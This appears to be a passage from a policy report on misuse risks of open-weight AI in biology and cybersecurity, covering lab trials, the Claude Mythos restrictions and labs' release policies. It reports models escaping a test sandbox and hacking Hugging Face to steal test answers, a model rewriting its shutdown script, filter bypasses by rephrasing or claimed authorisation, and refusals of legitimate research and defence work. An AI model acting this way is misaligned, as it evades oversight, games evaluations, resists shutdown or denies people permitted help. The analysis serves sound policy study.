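In biology, a model can give knowledge and advice, but people or machines must still do the physical work. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on both hacking and biology in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on a TechCrunch report, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that had both harmful and legitimate uses. Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

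CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison, which suggests that it blocks some. How many it blocks matters little once someone runs the weights privately.

To know the risk of releasing a model's weights, a developer therefore has to test what others could turn it into. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag puzzles.

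OpenAI concluded that even this training, using the company's own advanced methods, did not bring the model to "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means roughly that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. METR (2025) reviewed the training method for OpenAI but did not judge whether the company should release the weights.

This reassuring result for gpt-oss is now mainly of historical interest because it is weak evidence of what someone could make from newer models. By CAISI's rating, GLM-5.2 matches a leading closed model released four months after gpt-oss, and GLM-5.3 is stronger still.

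OpenAI also argued that the release would add little, because on most of its biology tests at least one existing open model already came close to the specially trained gpt-oss. This argument is reasonable for a single release but weaker when every developer uses it. Each new model may be only slightly better than the last open one, but a year of such releases adds up to a large change.

### Novices with AI in a real laboratory

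High scores on biology tests don't show that a beginner could do the work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than both novices with only the internet and experts.

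The results at the laboratory bench were very different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the usual safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled virus production, using a harmless virus.

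Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But about 69% of the AI group learned to keep human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also generally got further through the procedures. From all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

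So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The result is evidence against a very large effect of 2025 models on beginners, but it doesn't rule out that the models doubled their success rate.

Later work also attributes part of the trial's result to errors by the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. The beginners' lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how people normally gain by practice or by watching someone skilled, therefore explains less of the result than it first seemed to. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so model errors are probably a smaller obstacle now.

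Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and warn against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience for security, because some harmful work needs only basic skills. The trial partly supports this, because over half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard. But more than 90% of both groups failed to complete the whole sequence, even in a laboratory equipped for them.

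### Why a price from software does not transfer

The heaviest AI user in the trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost about $6 at GLM-5.3's output price. Each of Epoch AI's $1,000 attacks on Firefox used perhaps 2 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many. If tokens were the main cost, making a virus would be far cheaper than attacking a browser.

They are a minor cost in biology. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped and stocked laboratory. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up the laboratory, so the trial can't show what either would cost or whether AI would help. An agent can place an order, as the phone study showed, but the supplier may refuse it, and somebody would still need a suitable place to work.

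Failed attempts also waste far more time and material than they do on a private copy of a browser. Cells take days to grow, and a mistake may not show until a later step. If each attempt takes a week, a lab can run only eight in a row in eight weeks, however cheap the model is. Running more in parallel takes more materials, equipment and trained staff.

The agent must therefore choose its experiments well, which is difficult for current models. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The criteria follow what each laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. Still, the agents interpreted earlier results well and did much better with a one-sentence hint, so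 their weakness seems to be picking out what matters. An experienced biologist could supply that hint, but a novice probably could not.

Laboratory robots might eventually replace some of the hands-on skill. OpenAI has begun to test for this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra runs a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. The simulation leaves out the problems of buying, maintaining and getting access to the machines, so it can't provide the missing cost estimate either.

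### A few answers or many agents

Someone who already has a laboratory and the skill to use it may need only a few good answers, which cost almost nothing. For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models a legitimate question about preparing patient samples, and an expert colleague graded the reports. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 85% for 5 cents, and Kimi K3 scored 85% for 99 cents. Claude Opus 5 scored 75% for $2.15, while Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. One question is a very small test, but it shows how cheap expert-level answers have become and how refusals can obstruct ordinary research.

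Limits on chips or on the number of agents would do little to prevent this kind of misuse, because even a slow desktop can produce a few answers overnight. Closing an account afterwards doesn't take those answers back. A provider's model has to refuse when the request is made, and the provider can fix a model that fails to. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Z.ai can't make the same fix to copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

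Misuse that depends on volume is more exposed, because the apps, hosts and providers it relies on get many chances to notice and interrupt it. A scam run through phone agents needs accounts that stay active for weeks, and a large hacking campaign may need rented chips or a provider for just as long. The model may still be the easiest part to replace, since GUI-Owl is free and runs on one graphics card.

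## The restrictions on Claude Mythos and what remained available

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking to release publicly, and gave it only to selected defenders. Two months later the US government restricted two newer Anthropic models, and the public lost access to one of them for almost three weeks. Capable open-weight models stayed available throughout, so these events are some of the best evidence on what restricting frontier models can achieve.

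| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic gives about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic announces places for about 150 more |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts both new models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| June 16 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
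| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Accounts of GLM-5.2's release date differ because Z.ai released it in two steps. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan got the model on June 13, and the weights followed on June 16 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). CAISI (2026) also gives June 16. The later date matters more here because nobody could withdraw the model once its weights were public.

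### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets defenders look for flaws in important software before attackers have similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose the partners and offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

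The main safeguard was this choice of users. Anthropic also used automated classifiers to monitor for several categories of use, including prohibited ones, according to hugobowne's *Section 3*, a summary of part of the model's system card.

In June the 150 new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. They came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Anthropic therefore never expected the restriction to last and meant it to give defenders a head start.

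Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released a week later, use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. It also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which lets it study attempts to get around the classifiers.

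### The order of June 12

The Commerce Department's letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign person could use either new model. This applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter took effect as soon as Anthropic received it, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American defenders. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would stay available. Mythos Preview was presumably one of them, though the statement doesn't name it.

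The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the order cut off an ability that anyone could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't check the opposing case.

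The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export, although its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote access to software was not one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the department often sends companies private letters like this one about specific foreign buyers, but had never used one to cover every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

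The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored access to that model for some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

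Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and to warn it promptly of serious ways to bypass Anthropic's safeguards. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments.

### Vetted access at OpenAI and later at Anthropic

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI avoided an order by agreeing. Mayer Brown adds that OpenAI told the government about the partners' participation and called the arrangement a "short-term step".

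OpenAI kept a second limit after the wider release. SC Media reports that GPT-5.6's strongest security functions are available only through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Defenders have to apply, but in its July post about Hugging Face, the programme's newest member, OpenAI (2026) doesn't explain how it checks applicants.

Anthropic has also moved from choosing partners to taking applications. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. By default, the company keeps users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, and it is developing a system that would run the same checks on data that customers store themselves. The price has fallen from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2, so vetting now keeps out far more people than price does.

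### 423 Firefox fixes in a month

Mozilla produced the best-documented result of the early access, fixing 423 security bugs in Firefox in April. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* compares this with about 420 over the previous 14 months. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) gives an average of 21.5 fixes a month for 2025, and Mozilla's chart shows 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026. By those figures, 420 fixes took closer to 15 months.

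According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs, all fixed in Firefox 150, and people outside Mozilla reported 41. Mozilla's staff found the other 111, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by older methods. Mythos Preview therefore helped find roughly 308 of the 423, or 73%. Some of the bugs were very old, including one that had been in the browser for 20 years.

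It's harder to say how much of this required Mythos Preview. Mozilla had already built a harness that writes and runs a test for each suspected bug, which removes most false reports. It first ran the harness with Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, and found many serious bugs. Monthly fixes had tripled before April. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and a first sweep with a new tool also finds flaws that have built up over many years. Mozilla does say that the newer model made the whole process more effective.

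The number of fixes also doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to take over Firefox, and Mozilla doesn't normally check whether a bug can be exploited in practice. Even after the sweep, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six later versions of Firefox, partly by studying published fixes.

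Other partners had similar results. By June, Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 notable organisations disclosed serious flaws at a rate 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners also had up to $100 million of free use for the search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

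The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports on two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses Anthropic had published to show what Mythos could do. But recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding it, so these studies don't show that a small model could have done Mozilla's sweep.

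Epoch AI found a much clearer advance in building exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Exploit building is the ability a restriction most needs to keep from attackers, but it also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real.

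### What the restrictions cost defenders

Most defenders never had access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic admitted about 200 organisations, but estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced security tools. Under the June order, partners who had already passed Anthropic's checks then lost access to Mythos 5. Some US partners got it back after two weeks, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners at the end of the month.

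In July, filters on publicly available models hindered an urgent investigation at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. The company had discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent had used a malicious dataset to run code on one machine, collected passwords and keys, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions.

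The security team first tried to analyse the log with frontier models through their providers' interfaces, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours, where such work would usually take days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) doesn't name the frontier models, but Fortune (2026) reports that the first one tried came from a leading US company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, partly because this keeps stolen passwords and attack data in-house.

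On July 21 OpenAI reported that the attack had come from its own models. It said GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had broken out of a closed test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills, then broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left its usual filters off for the evaluation. Hugging Face's staff, meanwhile, couldn't get past the filters on the public frontier models. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber.

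Some commentators used the episode to argue against restricting American models. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, as writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". But Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. The episode shows that vetted access helps in an emergency only if the defender already has it. A company without GLM-5.2 or an equivalent would have had to work more slowly, and one without its own chips would have had to rent a server. The episode isn't evidence about the June order, which the government had already lifted.

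### The case that open models made it pointless

Two security writers concluded in June that the restrictions made little sense. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Uren (2026) calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle". Uren doesn't mention GLM-5.2 and relies on older models. An independent evaluation had found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 competitive with closed models one to two months older on structured hacking tasks, but weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws.

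Uren also cites the case of the unskilled attacker who broke into 14 companies with Claude and GPT. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the attacker rephrased the request and insisted that the work was authorised. Uren concludes that a provider can't tell crime from legitimate testing without knowing who the user is, and that governments should focus on securing computer systems.

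That inference is at least as good an argument for vetted access as for giving up on restrictions, since vetting is how a provider finds out who the user is. Uren's claim that the same attacker could now get equal results by running Qwen 3.6 locally is less certain. Uren cites no test, and small models did badly at long plans in the experiments described earlier.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe puts more weight on secrecy than on skill. Attackers who used a frontier model had to keep replacing closed accounts, and the provider's logs could later expose their targets and methods. Running GLM-5.2 on eight rented or purchased chips avoids both problems. Saxe finds it perverse that the government shut defenders out of Mythos, which staff monitor around the clock for misuse, just as attackers got a good, unmonitored model. Saxe would rather spread the best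 models widely among defenders, even if some attackers get them too.

Some early evidence suggests that attackers were interested in GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could use prompts to get around its refusals. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-written attack programs seen so far weren't very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI at scale.

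### The months that the restriction may have bought

GLM-5.2 gave attackers privacy but not the capabilities of Mythos. The claim in the headline of SecureWorld's *Alert* that it had caught up depends mostly on a single test by Semgrep. The test covered one kind of flaw, in which a website lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier in a request. GLM-5.2 scored about 39%, but it was compared with Claude Code, which scored 32% to 37%, and not with Mythos. Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that open models had not matched Mythos's most consequential abilities.

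GLM-5.2 fell well short of Mythos Preview in government tests. In the 32-step network attack described earlier, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, while Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched some closed models, all of which were released before Mythos Preview.

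Kimi K3, which followed in July, was still well behind the leading US models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, and completed the attack once in 10 attempts. On 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on about 20.

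GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could build complete exploits, came out in August. By that measure, the limited release in April kept this ability from unmonitored users for four to five months, somewhat less than Anthropic had predicted. Mozilla fixed hundreds of bugs in that time, but many other organisations may have needed longer, because Anthropic's partners were finding flaws faster than people could verify and repair them.

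The June order is much harder to defend on these grounds. It cut off public access to Fable 5 for 19 days, while Mythos 5 was already available only to trusted partners. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass that led to the order offered attackers nothing new. The order's main lasting benefits were probably the improved classifier and Anthropic's commitments to share information, and the government might have obtained both without switching off the models.

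Uren and Saxe's argument is stronger for ordinary crime. An attacker who guesses weak passwords or reuses published attack code doesn't need Mythos, so restricting it does little to stop them. The restriction mattered for the smaller number of attackers who could have used a model to turn unknown or newly fixed flaws into working attacks. But they could also turn to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had put on general sale in April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. The public version had filters and OpenAI could close accounts, but the 14 break-ins show that such controls had worked poorly on earlier models.

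### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what attackers would have done if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. GPT-5.5 is the nearest comparison, and its release led to no catastrophe. That might mean the fears about Mythos were exaggerated, or that OpenAI's safeguards held. GPT-5.5 may also have been too weak to cause a catastrophe, since Epoch AI puts it only about 3 months ahead of the earlier trend in building exploits, compared with 7 months for Mythos Preview.

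The benefit to defenders would be easier to measure. Mozilla says it can easily swap one model for another in its system, so it could run Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same past version of Firefox with the same budget and count what each finds. Its published figures come from different months and involved different amounts of work, so they don't show how much the model itself contributed.

Attack statistics wouldn't show how useful the June order was either. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights four days into the order, which could have increased attacks that summer, while defenders were fixing flaws at a record rate, which could have reduced them.

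## Proposals for controlling misuse by people who build their own agents

The limited release of Mythos Preview kept one ability from unmonitored users for four to five months. Whether a few months are worth having is the main question in the debate about AI misuse. The case for access restriction depends on three premises:

- The harm needs a frontier model, so a weaker model would fail.
- People who intend the harm cannot soon get an equally strong model.
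- The restriction costs defenders less than it costs attackers.

If any of these is false for some kind of misuse, restriction does little good there and may do harm.

### How well the premises hold

Much misuse doesn't need a frontier model. GUI-Owl, which has 8 billion parameters, carried out most of the scams and false posts in the Chinese phone study. Building exploits for well-defended software needed a frontier model until GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, and the hardest targets may still need one. According to jyn, GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scores 54.4%. In biology, nobody has shown which model would be strong enough, because the one large laboratory trial used models from 2025 and found no clear benefit.

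Would-be attackers can expect a model that matches the leading labs' models within months. AISI's best measurement of this lag, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about five months. Jyn is more cautious and expects a GLM model at Astra's level by about September 2027. Refusals don't add to the delay, since a group called DealignAI has already published a version of GLM-5.3 Flash with its refusals removed. Some attackers don't wait for such a model, like the one who broke into 14 companies using ordinary Claude and Codex accounts.

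How much a model restriction hinders defenders depends on who gets vetted access and when. Hugging Face had no such access when it was attacked, and the public models' filters blocked its investigation. Jyn argues that a blanket ban on Mythos or Astra would take away defenders' best tool when they most need it, and prefers access for approved organisations. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, the restriction hardly affects attackers, so it hinders defenders for little benefit.

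### Falling costs and a moving frontier

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why restrictions become less effective over time. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. More people can then afford that level, which they call the access effect. Everyone also gets more performance from the same budget, which they call the performance effect. A capability therefore spreads while the companies with the largest budgets move on to new ones.

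A simple calculation shows how long the access effect takes by itself. If a capability costs *K* to train today and the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, someone with a budget of *B* can afford it after

t = log(K / B) / log(g) years.

If *K* is $100 million and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, a lab with $10 million would wait 2.1 years, one with $1 million 4.2 years, and a team with SERA's $2,000 almost ten years.

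Outsiders in 2026 waited only months for a base model, because labs that could afford to train one gave it away. Falling costs help to explain how Z.ai could train its base model for perhaps $19 million, but everyone else simply downloaded it. A policy that only slowed the fall in costs, for example by limiting chip sales, would therefore leave the fastest route, downloading, open. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that labs short of chips respond by making their methods more efficient. It accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive models.

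The leading labs' advantage protects other people only if someone uses it for defence. A ministry with easily guessed passwords is still vulnerable, even if a lab elsewhere has a stronger model than the attackers do. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the leading labs should test for dangerous capabilities and share what they learn, since they will usually encounter those capabilities first. Governments should then prepare for the capabilities to spread, or intervene to slow the spread of the most dangerous ones.

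### Nonproliferation, buffers and resilience

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts more weight on slowing the spread of capable AI, borrowing the idea of nonproliferation from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It proposes that governments track advanced chips and stop smuggling, that labs protect their model weights from theft, and that models have safeguards against helping terrorists. Chip controls would mainly hinder misuse that requires running many agents at once.

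Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, objects to making this the main strategy in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). As the cost of a capability falls, a government has to watch more people. At first it might monitor a few data centres, but eventually it would have to monitor ordinary computers. GLM-5.3 Flash already runs on a $9,500 desktop, which is close to an ordinary computer.

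Toner instead proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Restriction can be useful during this time only if defenders use it to prepare. The buffer is long enough for a given system if the system's owners can find the flaws, fix them and install the fixes before the capability is widely available.

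By this standard, the same five months can be plenty for Firefox, which updates weekly, but far too little for routers and phones. Jyn notes that critical systems may need a technician on site or a carefully staged rollout, so installing fixes still takes a lot of work even though finding flaws no longer does. Jyn wants governments to fund security staff at hospitals and local authorities, require frequent penetration tests, and set repair deadlines based on risk. These measures would help defenders fix more flaws within the same buffer.

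In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, or limiting the damage from misuse and recovering from it. They expect attempts at nonproliferation to fail. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and browsers. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

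The evidence on hacking supports their point about context, since providers' filters let some real attackers through and blocked Hugging Face's defenders. But their argument is weaker for harms that spread before anyone can respond. A released pathogen can't be recalled the way a stolen password can be changed. Resilience is still possible in biology because misuse there involves physical steps. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would work whatever model the customer had used.

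The three positions differ mostly on how fast defences can improve and how bad a failure would be. Toner's approach fits the software cases best, since Mozilla's fixes show that a short head start can be useful. Resilience suits scams better, because small models are already good enough to carry them out. Nonproliferation is most justified when one successful attack could be catastrophic and defences take years to build, but even then it works only until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

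### Z.ai's short delay

Developers of open-weight models can create a small buffer by publishing the weights after they launch the service. Z.ai did this when it announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 and promised the weights in two weeks. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted by eWeek, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

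Z.ai used the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards against malicious requests. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It also opened a public record of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Over 1,000 of them were rated critical or high. Z.ai offered to scan other projects for their maintainers.

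noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026) reports that the weights came out on August 25, three days early. The delay was therefore 11 days. In Anthropic's sample of Firefox patches, the median wait between publishing a fix and releasing it was alone 19 days, so many maintainers could not have found a flaw, fixed it and released the fix in 11 days.

The delay had other weaknesses. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash before those of the larger model. By September 2, users had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the larger model 94,403 times. Nobody has published hacking scores for Flash, so it is unclear how much its earlier release undermined the delay. The new safeguards also did little. Anthropic later bypassed them with simple methods, and Z.ai's own service did not block Epoch AI's work on Firefox.

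Delaying a release for testing is more useful if the results can still change the decision to release. Z.ai set the release date at the start, which suggests that it expected to publish whatever its partners found. Its licence adds a lasting check by requiring companies to pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially, but only if they sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue. This gives Z.ai some control over the largest cloud companies but doesn't help it stop an attacker from running the model on a rented server.

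### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek adopted a more formal policy, described in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and publishing its weights. DeepSeek will rate each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The rating compares the model with the strongest models already available.

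| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed ones | Extra risk analysis, mitigation, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence of a safety margin |

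DeepSeek's policy addresses the main weakness of open release. The filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights, so the company will test each candidate model without them (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*). In Concordia AI's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. OpenAI went further before releasing gpt-oss by training the model to be dangerous and then testing it, which comes closer to what a determined attacker would do.

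Another weakness of the tiers is that they compare models with one another. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched the hacking ability of Mythos 5, but stronger closed models were already available, so it would probably have been L2 under DeepSeek's scheme. If open-weight models stay five months behind, they may never reach the strictest tier, however dangerous they become. Each time a lab publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek can release anything weaker under standard procedures. Like OpenAI's similar argument for gpt-oss, this is reasonable for a single company but lets the least careful lab set the standard for the rest.

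The rating will also depend on the test. In Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored higher than any closed model on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, but well below Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. It could be rated L3 on the first test and L2 on the second. DeepSeek leaves such questions to expert judgement, not fixed numbers, and doesn't promise to publish the full analysis for its strongest models. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from its own departments and invites outside experts when needed. Liu doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

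MiniMax is trying another method, publishing a model with some of its abilities restricted. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax's new M4 found serious flaws in widely used software and broke some modern encryption schemes in tests. MiniMax limited certain capabilities in the public version and will offer them only to approved research institutions in China. Whether this works depends on how cheaply others can train the abilities back in. GLM-5.3 acquired most of its skill at building exploits through further training alone, though Z.ai is much better equipped for that than most attackers.

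### Rules for people who modify models

Lawmakers have also tried to assign duties to people who modify a model after its release. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million would have become responsible for the result. Below that level, the original developer's duty of care would have extended to the modified version.

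Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing among other things that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. In its 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the European Commission set a threshold relative to the compute used to train the original model. Anyone who uses more than a third of that amount to modify a general-purpose model becomes its legal provider, with duties limited to the modification. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations for ordinary models and a third of 10^25 for those the Commission classes as posing systemic risk.

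At the chip efficiency assumed earlier for GLM-5, one GPU-hour does about 7.2 × 10^17 operations. Alibaba reports training Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 6.9 × 10^24 operations for SERA's base model. This makes it possible to compare the thresholds with the small budgets in earlier cases:

| | Operations | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Multiple of SERA's run |
|---|---|---|---|
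| Princeton hacking agent, 8 GPU-hours | 5.8 × 10^18 | $16 | 1/120 |
| SERA, data and training | 6.9 × 10^20 | $1,920 | 1 |
| EU, ordinary base model of unknown compute | 3.3 × 10^22 | $93,000 | 48 |
| EU, one third of Qwen 3-32B | 2.3 × 10^24 | $6.4 million | 3,300 |
| SB 1047, modified version of a covered model | 3 × 10^25 | $83 million | 43,000 |

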